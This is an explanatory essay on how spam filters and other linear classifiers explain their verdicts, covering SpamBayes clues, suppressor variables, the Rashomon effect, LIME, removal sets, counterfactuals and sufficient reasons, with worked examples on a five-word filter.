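SpamBayes shows its evidence to ordinary users. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009) advise anyone puzzled by a verdict to look at the "clues", which both the web interface and the Outlook plug-in display. The list of clues covers only the words the filter used, each with its spam probability and, in the plug-in, the number of legitimate and spam training messages that contained it. According to *Show message*, a SpamBayes feature request, the filter ignores words with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 and uses at most 150 of the rest.

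A clue's probability also takes account of how often the filter has seen the word. Linux Journal's *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* explains the method, which mixes the word's record with a prior belief:

f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

Here p is the probability from the training counts, n the number of training messages with the word, x the value for a word never seen before, and s the weight given to x. With x = 0.5 and s = 0.45, a word seen in one legitimate message and no spam gets 0.155. After ten such messages, it gets 0.022.

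*Sample spam clues for white-on-white message* (Norton, 2003) is a clue list that a user posted to the project's mailing list. It comes from an obvious advertisement for a sexual product that scored only 5%. The spammer had mixed the sales pitch with scraps of literary prose in white letters on a white background, which the filter read but the recipient couldn't see. Of the 86 clues, 57 pointed to legitimate mail, including "sympathy" and "lichen", and 29 pointed to spam.

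A second likely cause is that Norton's filter had already learned this message, or a copy of it, as legitimate mail. Twenty-eight of the clues had occurred in exactly one legitimate message and no spam. They include the spammer's address, the oddly spelt subject line, and strings such as "shippingfor", where the hidden prose ran into the sales pitch. Hardly any genuine email would contain these. The log-odds of the 28 clues add up to about −47 and those of the other 58 to about +10, so the one wrong label probably did more damage than the hidden prose.

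SpamBayes doesn't add up its clues this way, so its list is not a list of contributions. It computes one score for spam, S, and another for legitimate mail, H. Each is based on a sum of logarithms, which a chi-squared formula turns into a number between 0 and 1. *Spambayes repeatedly classifies messages* (Peters, 2003) gives the final score as (1 + S − H) / 2. Norton's message had S = 0.001 and H = 0.893, so its final score was 0.054. A reader can check this arithmetic but can't tell how much of the 0.054 is due to "lichen", because the effect of each clue depends on the others.

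The developers gave up the simple sum to get scores that better reflected uncertainty, though this made the explanation less exact. SpamBayes' *Background Reading* reports that Graham's formula gave nearly every message a score close to 0 or 1, including the ones it got wrong. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, writes that when a message contained a lot of evidence in both directions, Bayesian combining became absurdly confident, whereas the new formula gave a score near 0.5. SpamBayes calls such messages "unsure". The two scores also separate cases that a single total mixes up, since both are high when the evidence conflicts and both are low when the message resembles nothing in the training data.

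Weak clues can add up to strong evidence. In *Spam Clues*, the developer Montanaro, replying to a user, picked out ten words that a virus scanner had added to the bottom of a message, such as "checked", "database:" and "version:". Their probabilities ran from 0.31 to 0.39, so each was weak evidence, but multiplied together as odds, the ten would favour legitimate mail by more than 500 to 1. A display limited to the few strongest clues would probably leave out all ten.

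SpamAssassin's report is the easiest to read. The template in Apache's *10 default prefs* prints the message's total points and the number required, then a line for each matching rule with its points, name and description. One description given in SpamAssassin's configuration manual is "Claims compliance with senate bill 1618". People write these descriptions, so they are easier to understand than "ff0000". The points add up exactly to the total, but they don't correspond to odds.

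The report is much less informative about what the program has learned. According to SpamAssassin's plug-in documentation, the Bayesian classifier contributes to the total through rules with names beginning "BAYES". A single item in the list can therefore stand for the entire classifier, so the user learns how many points the classifier added but not which words were responsible.

### Paths, rules and curves

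In a decision tree, the explanation of a verdict is instead the path of tests that the message followed. A tree can reproduce the five-word filter's verdicts on all 32 possible bags of words. One such tree tests the example message first for "winner" (present), then for "meeting" (present) and "invoice" (absent), and then rejects it.

This path is as faithful to the tree as the list of contributions is to the filter, but the two look very different. "Free" and "click" don't appear on the path, because a message with "winner" and "meeting" but no "invoice" is classified as spam whether or not it contains them. "Invoice" does appear, although the message doesn't contain it, and so does "meeting". A path shows which tests came up, but not whether each result pointed towards spam or away from it, so a reader could easily conclude that "meeting" counted against the message, when it is the strongest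 evidence in its favour.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that applies decides. This one also matches the five-word filter on every possible message:

1. If none of "free", "winner" and "click" is present, deliver.
2. If "meeting" is absent, reject.
3. If "winner" is present and "invoice" is absent, reject.
4. If "winner" is present with "free" or "click", reject.
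5. If "free" and "click" are present and "invoice" is absent, reject.
6. Otherwise, deliver.

The third rule rejects the example message. Many people would find "it contains 'winner' and not 'invoice'" easier to understand than five numbers. But that sentence explains the decision only because the first two rules didn't apply, so the full explanation includes them, and explanations get longer further down the list. The rules also don't show how close a decision was. The same rule rejects the example message, with odds of 40 to 1, and a message with only "winner" and "meeting", with odds of less than 2 to 1.

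Generalized additive models keep the sum but replace each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a function of one feature, fitted to the data in training, and a person can view it as a graph. For a word that is either present or absent, the curve has only two points, so it is equivalent to a single weight in a linear filter. The curves help with features that have many values, such as the number of links in a message. Suppose messages with ten links are often spam, while those with none are mostly personal mail and those with sixty are mostly newsletters people signed up for. A curve can rise and then fall to fit this pattern, whereas a single weight can only make the score rise or fall steadily with the number of links. To explain a decision, the reader looks up the message's value on each curve and adds the results, as on a nomogram.

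Word-based filters have long used a rough version of this. SpamBayes turns the number of recipients into a token for the nearest power of two, and each token gets its own spam probability. The result is a stepped curve that training can shape freely.

Neither version lets one feature change the effect of another. If "free" were suspicious in most mail but harmless next to "meeting", a tree could learn this by splitting on "meeting" and testing for "free" separately in each branch. A generalized additive model needs an extra term for the pair, which a program can display as a coloured grid. The contributions still add up to the score, but the pair's contribution belongs to both words and can't be divided between them using the model's terms alone.

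## When do a filter's weights mislead?

A weight of 3.00 for "winner" means that a message with the word scores exactly 3.00 higher than the same message without it. Readers usually also conclude that "winner" is strong evidence of spam, or that this word rather than another is responsible for the verdict. Those are claims about mail, and they can be false even when every weight in the list is correct.

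### The same evidence twice

Suppose the five-word filter gets a sixth word, "prize", which occurs in exactly the same messages as "winner". It then has the same ratio of 20 and the same weight of 3.00. The example message, with "prize" in it, now has odds of

2/3 × 6 × 20 × 20 × 4 × 1/8 = 800 to 1

instead of 40 to 1. Nothing new has come to light, because anyone who had seen "winner" already knew that "prize" was there too. The pair occurs in 10% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, so its true ratio is still 20. But naive Bayes assumes that the words occur independently, which would put both of them in only 1% of spam and 0.0025% of legitimate mail, a ratio of 400.

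The filter would have rejected that message anyway, but double counting can also change a verdict. A message containing "winner", "meeting" and "invoice" has spam odds of 0.83 to 1, so the filter narrowly delivers it. Adding "prize" raises the odds to 16.7 to 1, and the filter rejects it. The list of contributions correctly shows what the filter computed, +3.00 for "winner" and +3.00 for "prize", but a reader who treats these as two separate pieces of evidence is double counting too.

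The same thing happens with evidence for legitimate mail. The ten words from a virus scanner's footer together favoured legitimate mail by more than 500 to 1. If they rarely occur outside that footer, the ten are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, or about 2 to 1.

Selecting features by mutual information, as Sahami and colleagues did, doesn't prevent double counting. It scores each feature separately, so "prize" would rank as high as "winner" and both would stay. Naive Bayes often still gets the verdict right, because the total only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. An explanation suffers more, because double counting inflates the contributions it shows the reader.

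### Which word gets the blame?

Logistic regression avoids double counting because it fits all the weights together. Suppose it learns the same weights as before for the other words, and a combined weight of 3.00 for "winner" and "prize". The training mail doesn't determine how to divide the 3.00, because every message contains both words or neither, so only the sum of their weights affects its score. Weights of 3.00 and 0 fit the mail exactly as well as 1.50 and 1.50, or even 10.00 and −7.00.

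What settles the matter is usually a penalty, an extra cost on large weights that most training programs include to keep them from becoming extreme. A squared penalty charges for the sum of the squared weights. If the two weights are 1.50 + t and 1.50 − t, that sum is

(1.50 + t)² + (1.50 − t)² = 4.50 + 2t²,

which is smallest when t is zero. The words therefore share the credit equally. An absolute penalty charges for the size of each weight without squaring it. Weights of 10.00 and −7.00 would cost 17.00, but every split without a negative weight costs 3.00, so the penalty is indifferent between them. A program that adjusts one weight at a time may then give everything to whichever word it reaches first. If the two words differ in a few messages, the slightly more useful one tends to get nearly all the credit. (Both penalties would also pull the total a little below 3.00, which makes no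 difference to the argument.)

Goodman and Yih's filter gets an even split without any penalty, because both weights start at zero and every correction changes them equally.

The explanation of the example message now depends on a technical choice unrelated to mail. If the weight is split evenly between "winner" and "prize", they contribute 1.50 each, and "free" is the strongest evidence for spam at 1.79. With an absolute penalty, either "winner" or "prize" may be the strongest at 3.00, and the other is missing from the list. The score is 3.69 in all three cases, and each list accurately describes its own filter.

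The filters give different scores only when a message contains one of the two words without the other. A message with "winner", "click" and "meeting" but no "prize" scores 1.90 if "winner" has the full weight, 0.40 if the weight is split evenly and −1.10 if "prize" has it all, so two of the filters reject the message and the third delivers it. A test on mail like the training mail would never have revealed this disagreement. A display could avoid the problem by grouping words that nearly always occur together and showing their combined contribution, here 3.00, which doesn't depend on the split.

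Biologists face a similar difficulty when they use a model to find out which genes matter. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity identify different genes as important. It traces the reported explanation to the hyperparameter grid, the settings that researchers try before choosing a model.

### A large weight on an irrelevant feature

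Fitting the weights together can also give a large weight to a feature unrelated to spam. On a hypothetical server, every spam message has three links in its text and every legitimate message has one. Mailing lists add a footer with up to six more links, whether or not the message is spam. The filter has two features, the total number of links (x₁) and the number in the footer (x₂).

The footer count alone doesn't show whether a message is spam. The total is unreliable too, because a message with five links could be spam with two of them in the footer or legitimate with four. But the total minus the footer count, x₁ − x₂, is always three for spam and one for legitimate mail. Weights of +1 on x₁ and −1 on x₂, with a threshold of 2, therefore classify every message correctly.

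For a legitimate message with four footer links, the total link count contributes +5 to the score and the footer link count contributes −4. Deleting the footer would lower both counts by four and leave the score unchanged, so the −4 doesn't mean that the footer links counted in the message's favour. Naive Bayes sets each feature's weight separately, so it would have given the footer count no weight, but it also couldn't have used that count to correct the total.

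Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same arithmetic to warn brain researchers against treating a classifier's weights as a map of brain activity. A surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the distractor. The best classifier again has weights of +1 and −1. They also constructed a case in which the irrelevant sensor gets twice the weight of the relevant one. The irrelevant sensor's correlation with the class is 0.04, compared with 0.83 for the relevant sensor, but using both raises the correlation to 0.92. Keeping only the features with the largest weights therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

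Their correction replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. For a single score,

a ∝ Σw,

where w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of covariances between the features, and a is what they call the activation pattern. In the example with links, the score x₁ − x₂ is the number of links in the text. The total number of links varies with it, so x₁ gets a positive value. The footer count doesn't, so x₂ gets zero. Haufe and colleagues conclude that weights are safe to interpret directly only if the features are uncorrelated, which words in real mail rarely are. Brain researchers still use the correction: *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to the weights of a linear classifier.

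The pattern also helps with "winner" and "prize". Both words get the same value because they have the same covariance with the score, however training divided the 3.00 between them. The pattern shows which features go along with a high score across a whole collection of mail. It doesn't describe how the filter reached a verdict, and multiplying its values by a message's features doesn't give the score.

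### Which explanation methods give credit to a suppressor?

More elaborate explanation methods often mislead in the same way as plain weights. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested a range of these methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left, while a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the class signal was strongest.

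They then measured how well each method ranked the pixels related to the class above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The activation pattern scored close to 1. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, scored about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the classifier gets. Permutation importance also rated the upper right patch, which contained only the distractor, as more important than the lower left patch, which contained only the signal.

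Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the experiment with algebra. They took two features with correlated noise, only one of them related to the class, and worked out what each method reports for the best possible classifier:

| Method | What it reports | Credit for the unrelated feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers in the model | yes |
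| LIME | weights of a linear model fitted around one input | yes |
| SHAP | shares of the score, based on Shapley values | yes |
| Permutation importance | extra error after shuffling a feature | yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | the smallest change that reverses the verdict | yes |
| Activation pattern | covariance of the feature with the score | none |
| M-plot | average score at each value of the feature | none |
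| FIRM | how much that average varies | none |

The three methods that avoid this error all use the correlations in the data, not just the model. But using correlations isn't enough to avoid it, because a version of SHAP that does so still gives the unrelated feature some credit. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends this kind of test to image problems that no linear classifier can solve.

Whether such credit is an error depends on what "important" means. Both papers by Wilming's group count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the class. By that standard, the first five methods fail. But the classifier needs the footer count, and shuffling it would cause mistakes, so permutation importance describes the model correctly. The tests show which methods can mislead someone who wants to learn about the data. In a medical example from the 2021 paper, a disease marker may have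 a different normal level in men and women, so a model does better if it knows the patient's sex, even if the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who sees a large weight on sex could wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk.

It is hard to say how much this matters for spam. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors are widespread in real data. Their example is age, which a model may need in order to interpret blood pressure. The algebra assumes a feature unrelated to the class, but Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to it. A milder form of the effect seems likely in a word-based filter. "Unsubscribe" might get a negative weight because it helps identify newsletters, where "click" is harmless, even if spam contains it just as often.

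### Equally accurate filters, different reasons

"Winner" and "prize" are an extreme case of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that many different equations often have about the same minimum error rate. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models fit well but lead to different conclusions about how nature produced the data.

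Researchers now use the term "Rashomon set" for the models that are nearly as good as the best one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as all models whose loss, a measure of error, is within a chosen percentage of the lowest observed loss. If the lowest loss is 0.100 and the tolerance is 5%, every model with a loss of up to 0.105 is in the set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) follows Semenova and colleagues in using the number of such models as one measure of the Rashomon effect. It distinguishes this number from how often the models disagree about individual inputs, and notes that models can also rank features differently while making identical predictions.

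The decision tree that reproduces all 32 verdicts of the five-word filter is one such case, since its path for the example message leaves out "free" and "click". *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* says such differences raise the question of whether the explanations are faithful. The difference here doesn't show that either explanation is unfaithful, because the filter and the tree reach the verdict in different ways. It does mean that "the filter rejected this because of 'free'" may be true of one program and false of another, even if their verdicts match on every message.

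Explaining a single model more carefully won't reveal this. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate a feature's importance only for the model they are given. One remedy is to look at the whole set of good models, which researchers can now list or represent for some kinds of model, including decision trees. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* describes model class reliance, a method that gives the lowest and highest importance a feature has in any good model. Weights can be reported as ranges in the same way. Among the splits without negative weights, the weight of "winner" ranges from 0 to 3.00, while the pair's weight stays at 3.00, so a reader would know to rely only on the pair's weight.

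A lender could also abuse the freedom to choose among equally accurate models by deploying the one that puts the least weight on an applicant's postcode, then truthfully reporting that postcode hardly mattered. The EU Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", but this would not by itself prevent the abuse, since the lender's explanation would be faithful. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls the risk "explanation hackability" and proposes a way to measure it. It finds, for each feature, the share of the good models that rank the feature among their top few, then subtracts the largest share from 100%.

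The three filters divide a combined weight of 3.00 between "winner" and "prize" as 3.00 and 0, 1.50 each, and 0 and 3.00. When words are ranked by absolute weight, the top word is "winner" in the first filter, "meeting" in the second and "prize" in the third. No word comes first in more than one of the three filters, so the shortfall for first place is two thirds.

One advantage of having so many good models is that some of them may be simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* argues that this is true for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. But a simple filter's reasons for a decision still may not be the only possible ones.

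### True explanations of bad classifiers

Weights that look wrong can be the most useful ones. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of posts to internet discussion groups, and the classifier got 94% of the test messages right. It wasn't linear and had no word weights to inspect, so Ribeiro and his colleagues used LIME to list the words behind individual decisions. The words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion.

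These words came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A naive Bayes classifier trained on groups of equal size would have given the word a weight of about 4.6, the logarithm of 99, far more than "winner" has in the five-word filter. *LIME*, a blog post about the method, reports a similar problem with another type of classifier, a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote. The forest was 92.4% accurate, and "Posting" occurred only twice in the Christianity messages it learned from.

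Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 819 web pages they had collected on each subject. Its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the unhelpful features by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages but only 88.6% on the newsgroup test. Anyone who used the newsgroup test alone would have chosen the worse classifier. Removing the headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning also improved the original classifier by marking words in LIME's lists that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in all, the retrained versions did much better on the web pages.

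A defender of weights can reply that the explanation here was correct. "Posting" did drive the verdicts, and the list was useful because it accurately described a bad classifier. The same reply applies to the other cases, because the filter does add 3.00 twice and does subtract for the footer links.

For some purposes, the reply is enough. An engineer who wants to know why a message went to junk, or a sender who only wants the next message to arrive, needs the calculation the filter performed, including its mistakes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* strongly criticizes weights and similar explanations, but it accepts that they can identify changes that would alter a model's output. It objects to expecting those changes to alter what the model predicts, here whether the message is actually spam.

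The reply doesn't help someone who uses the weights to judge whether the filter is any good. Removing header words such as "Posting" helped the newsgroup classifier on the web pages, while removing the footer count would make the link filter worse, even though a large weight on "Posting" and a large negative weight on footer links look equally arbitrary to a reader. Checking each feature against the labels distinguishes these two cases, because "Posting" is strongly associated with one class and the footer count with neither. It doesn't distinguish "Posting" from "winner", since both are strongly associated with a class in the training data. A reader who knows what the words mean has reason to suspect "Posting", but measuring how much a classifier depends on the peculiarities of its training data requires testing it on examples from another source.

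## Which words were enough, and which would change the verdict?

A list of contributions explains a score, but people who find a message in the junk folder usually ask about the verdict. The five-word filter would reject a message that scored 0.01 just as it rejects one that scores 3.69, and the list doesn't directly show how much of the evidence was needed. Some explanations address the verdict by naming either words whose deletion would have let the message through or facts that were enough for rejection whatever else the message contained.

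### Deleting words until the verdict changes

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, explain a verdict with a group of words from the document. Deleting all of these words changes the verdict, but deleting only some of them doesn't. A group like this is a removal set.

The example message contains "free", "winner", "click" and "meeting", and its odds of being spam are 40 to 1. Deleting a word divides the odds by that word's ratio:

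| Words deleted | Odds of spam | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| meeting | 320 to 1 | reject |
| click | 10 to 1 | reject |
| free | 6.7 to 1 | reject |
| winner | 2 to 1 | reject |
| free and click | 1.7 to 1 | reject |
| winner and click | 1 to 2 | deliver |
| winner and free | 1 to 3 | deliver |

No single deletion is enough to get the message delivered. The message has exactly two removal sets: "winner" with "free", and "winner" with "click". Deleting all three words would also get it delivered, but they don't form a removal set because deleting "winner" and either of the other two is already enough.

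Removal sets for the same verdict can differ in size. If the message also contained "invoice", its odds of being spam would be 20 to 1. Deleting "winner" alone would bring them to exactly even, which would change the verdict because the filter rejects a message only when spam is more likely than not. Deleting both "free" and "click" would also change the verdict, by bringing the odds to 0.83 to 1.

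Checking every group of words quickly becomes impossible. A document with 100 different words has 4,950 pairs, but about 17 trillion groups of ten. Martens and Provost's search program, SEDC, therefore tries the most promising groups first:

1. Delete each word on its own and compute the new score. Report any word that changes the verdict by itself.
2. Among the groups that haven't changed the verdict, take the one that lowered the score most.
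3. Add each of the document's other words to that group in turn, skipping any combination that contains a removal set already found, and compute the scores.
4. Report the combinations that change the verdict, keep the rest as candidates, and go back to step 2.

In step 1, no single deletion changes the verdict on the example message. Deleting "winner" lowers the score most, from 3.69 to 0.69, so the program next tries deleting a second word along with it. Deleting "winner" and "free" gives −1.10, and deleting "winner" and "click" gives −0.69, so the program finds both removal sets in the first round. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights, so it works on any classifier that gives a score.

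With a linear classifier, the first removal set the program finds is also one of the smallest. Deleting a word subtracts its contribution from the score, so the program in effect deletes words in order of contribution, largest first, until the verdict changes. Suppose this takes k words. Any smaller group of j words subtracts no more than the j words with the largest contributions, and deleting those wasn't enough. So no group of fewer than k words can change the verdict. Every word in the set is therefore needed, because leaving one out would leave only k − 1.

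Martens and Provost prove this both for features that record how often a word occurs and for features that record only whether it occurs, since deleting a word sets either kind to zero. Nonlinear models have no such guarantee, because the effect of deleting a word depends on which other words remain. For these models, the program can check afterwards whether any word in a group is unnecessary, but it may still miss a smaller group of different words.

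Unlike a list of contributions, a removal set doesn't depend on what counts as zero, only on the verdicts.

Removal sets still depend on how the weight is split between "winner" and "prize", which always occur together in the training mail. If "winner" has the pair's full weight of 3.00, the smallest removal sets contain "winner" and one other word. If the two words have 1.50 each, deleting "winner" and "free" lowers the score by only 3.29, and the smallest removal sets contain three words.

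### What happened with 73,730 words

Martens and Provost tested the method on a problem from online advertising. Advertisers don't want their ads to appear next to pornography, and a firm can help them avoid this by classifying web pages based on their text. When the classifier blocks a page, the firm may have to tell a customer why, and its engineers need to know whether the classifier made a mistake.

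The firm supplied 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content, and a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Each word's value for a page was its count on that page multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer words. The labels came from several sources, including paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Martens and Provost trained two support vector machines on 90% of the pages: a linear one, which added up contributions like the filters described so far, and a nonlinear one, which had no fixed weight for each word. The linear model classified 96.2% of the remaining pages correctly, and the nonlinear model 93.3%.

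They first looked for a global explanation, and none worked well. They trained a decision tree to imitate the models' verdicts, but could not get a small tree to do it accurately. A tree with 327 nodes, already too large to take in, matched the verdicts on only 87% of pages, and pruning it made the match worse.

Reading the linear model's weights was not much better. The five words with the largest weights were "welcome", "enter", "adult", "permanently" and "site". "Welcome" makes sense because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. But a list of the words with the largest weights would have to include more than 700 words to reach "porn", and more than 10,000 to reach "xxx".

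The list is also of little help in explaining individual pages. Martens and Provost tested it on 100 pages that the model had classified as adult, and they needed more than 2,000 of the top words, about 3% of the vocabulary, to form a removal set for even half the pages. A removal set for a single page contained far fewer words, but the words varied greatly from page to page. The removal sets for the 100 pages, at most ten per page, used 810 different words. One page was in Spanish, and its first removal set consisted of eight Spanish words.

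The search for removal sets of up to 30 words gave these results:

| | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with a removal set | 84% | 82% |
| Average number of words in the smallest one found | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average time to find the first | 3 seconds | 169 seconds |

The nonlinear model took longer because each score took longer to compute, not because the search went wrong more often. These times come from a desktop computer of the period running mostly Matlab code, so only their ratio is still informative.

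Fifteen words is a tiny fraction of a 73,730-word vocabulary, but it is a long answer for someone asking why their page was blocked. For 16% of the pages, the linear model had no removal set within the limit. These pages contained too much evidence, either many weak signs of adult content or many strong ones. The clearest cases can therefore be the hardest to explain this way, since nearly every offending word must be removed before the verdict changes. Martens and Provost suggest showing the best partial list in such cases.

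Mistaken adult classifications were easier to explain than correct ones. Of the pages that the model classified as adult but that were labeled non-adult, 90.3% had a removal set within the limit, with an average of 9.2 words. For correctly identified adult pages, the figures were 76.0% and 15.3 words.

Some of these apparent mistakes were errors in the labels. One page labelled as harmless had a removal set of 35 words that included "porn", "hardcore", "explicit" and "adults", so the model was almost certainly right and the label wrong. Others were real errors by the model. On one page, deleting "searches" and "airline" was enough to reverse the verdict. Another page seemed to be about investment funds, and the model had called it adult partly because of the words "investments" and "fund". Martens and Provost found that the most similar page was in the adult class and shared 44 of its 57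 words. They couldn't tell whether the labels were wrong or the pages had adult images that a text classifier would miss, but an engineer would know to check for both.

They also ran the search in reverse on the 46 adult pages that the model had missed, which showed the words that had outweighed the evidence of adult content. For one page, these were "watch" and "bikini". A person could then review such words. The reverse search is less useful for a page that really is harmless, because it would show, in effect, that the page would look offensive without any of its ordinary words.

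The study shows that the method finds short and sometimes useful explanations, but Martens and Provost acknowledge that they did not rigorously study how much insight people gain from them.

### Counterfactual explanations

A removal set is a special case of a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularized the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017) as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected without disclosing how the model works. For example, a rejected borrower might learn that earning a stated amount more would have got her the loan. The EU Court of Justice suggested a similar approach to explaining credit profiles.

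Counterfactuals can add words as well as delete them, but a person can't always sensibly act on a true one. For instance, deleting "winner" from the example message and adding "invoice" would bring the odds from 40 to 1 down to even. This counterfactual is true and as short as the removal sets, but it is bad advice for the club secretary announcing a raffle, who has no invoice to mention.

Another objection is that most decisions have many counterfactuals, and whoever writes the explanation chooses among them. A lender could always pick the one that mentions income and never the one that mentions postcode, and every explanation would still be true. A counterfactual also describes the model at only one moment. If the filter retrains overnight, a sender who follows yesterday's advice may still have the next message marked as spam.

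The change may also involve a feature unrelated to the class, as Wilming and colleagues showed algebraically. A borrower who takes the explanation as advice on becoming more creditworthy may therefore change something unrelated to creditworthiness.

Finally, a counterfactual applies only to the message it was computed for. The secretary can learn from it that her message would have arrived if she had left out "winner" and "free", but not whether her next message with those words will be rejected too, because its other words will be different.

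### Facts that fix the verdict

To predict the next verdict, she would need a sufficient reason. This is a group of facts about the input, none of them superfluous, that fixes the verdict whatever the other features are. For the example message, "winner" and "free" are a sufficient reason. In the worst case, the rest of the message would contain "meeting" and "invoice" but not "click". The odds of spam would then be

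2/3 × 20 × 6 × 1/8 × 1/2 = 5 to 1,

and the filter would still reject it. "Winner" alone isn't enough, since without "free" the worst case is 0.83 to 1.

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, showed how to find a smallest sufficient reason by sorting. Their method compares what each feature contributes now with the least it could contribute:

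| Fact about the message | Contribution now | Lowest possible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" is present | +3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| "free" is present | +1.79 | 0 | 1.79 |
| "click" is present | +1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| "invoice" is absent | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| "meeting" is present | −2.08 | −2.08 | 0 |

If every feature took its lowest value, the score would be −0.41 − 2.08 − 0.69 = −3.18, or odds of 1 to 24. Each fact the explanation fixes adds its difference back. The method adds the largest differences first and stops once the total is above zero. "Winner" raises the score to −0.18 and "free" raises it to 1.61, or odds of 5 to 1, so the method stops with those two facts.

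In symbols, if the differences are d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … and the worst-case score is −Φ, the method takes the smallest k for which

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k > Φ.

The result is a smallest sufficient reason because no other k − 1 facts can add more than the k − 1 largest differences do, and those weren't enough. The search for deletions finds a smallest removal set by the same logic.

The table also shows that a word's absence can be part of the reason. The presence of "winner" and the absence of "invoice" would be enough for rejection too, with worst-case odds of 1.7 to 1. In the worked example by Marques-Silva and colleagues, a naive Bayes classifier classifies radio listeners as young or old based on which of four stations they like. It classifies one listener as young, and the smallest sufficient reason is that the listener likes the first station and doesn't like the second.

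Sufficient reasons can shorten a decision tree's explanation. The tree that matches the five-word filter tested the example message for "winner", "meeting" and "invoice", but "winner" without "invoice" is enough for the verdict, so the test for "meeting" is superfluous. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, gives a similar example from a tree that classifies positions in noughts and crosses. The path for one position tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the verdict. He argues that even models called interpretable need separate explanations, because the number of superfluous tests on a path can grow without limit as features are added.

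That challenges Rudin's view that an interpretable model is its own explanation only if the explanation is supposed to show what the verdict depended on. The path correctly describes what the tree computed, including the superfluous test. The sufficient reason leaves that test out because the verdict didn't depend on it.

Sorting makes sufficient reasons quick to compute for linear classifiers, while other models can require far more computation. An earlier method for naive Bayes first translated the whole classifier into a logical diagram, which could take exponentially more time and memory as features increased. Marques-Silva and colleagues gave it two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory per classifier, and it succeeded on 9 of 37. Their own program can also list sufficient reasons one after another with little computation between them, and it never took more than 12 seconds to list up to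 a million for one input.

But the experiment also showed that a single decision can have far too many sufficient reasons to show a user. Across 94,174 inputs, the program found an average of more than 29,000 per input, even though it stopped counting at a million for any one input. Each reason is true and has no superfluous part, so the choice of which one or two to show would be largely arbitrary. The five-word filter has only four sufficient reasons for the example message: "winner" and "free"; "winner" and "click"; "winner" and the absence of "invoice"; and "free", "click" and the absence of "invoice".

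### A hundred words that aren't there

In the example message, "winner" and "free" form both a removal set and a sufficient reason, but with a larger vocabulary the two can consist of different words.

Suppose the filter learns 100 more words, perhaps including "agenda" and "regards", that are each twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each word halves the odds of spam when it is present, but none of them occurs in the example message. Absent words contribute nothing, so the message's odds are still 40 to 1, the list of contributions is unchanged, and the smallest removal sets still contain two words.

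The smallest sufficient reason grows from 2 facts to 99. It has to hold whatever the other features are, including for a message that contains all 100 new words. The filter now has 101 absent words that would each halve the odds, because "invoice" does so too. Even if the reason fixes "winner", "free" and "click" as present, the odds start at 40 to 1 with "meeting" in the message, and

- five halvings leave them at 40/32, or 1.25 to 1, so the filter rejects the message;
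- six leave them at 40/64, or 0.63 to 1, so the filter delivers it.

At most five of the 101 absent words can therefore be left off the list, so it must include the other 96. Adding the three words that are present makes 99 facts out of a possible 105. Leaving out "click" wouldn't shorten the list, because "click" is worth two halvings and two more absent words would have to replace it.

An explanation that begins "because the message contains 'winner', 'free' and 'click', and does not contain 'agenda', 'regards'…" and goes on to list another 94 absent words is correct and contains nothing unnecessary, but it would hardly help anyone. It is also only one of about 79 million equally short explanations, because there are that many ways to choose which five absent words to leave out.

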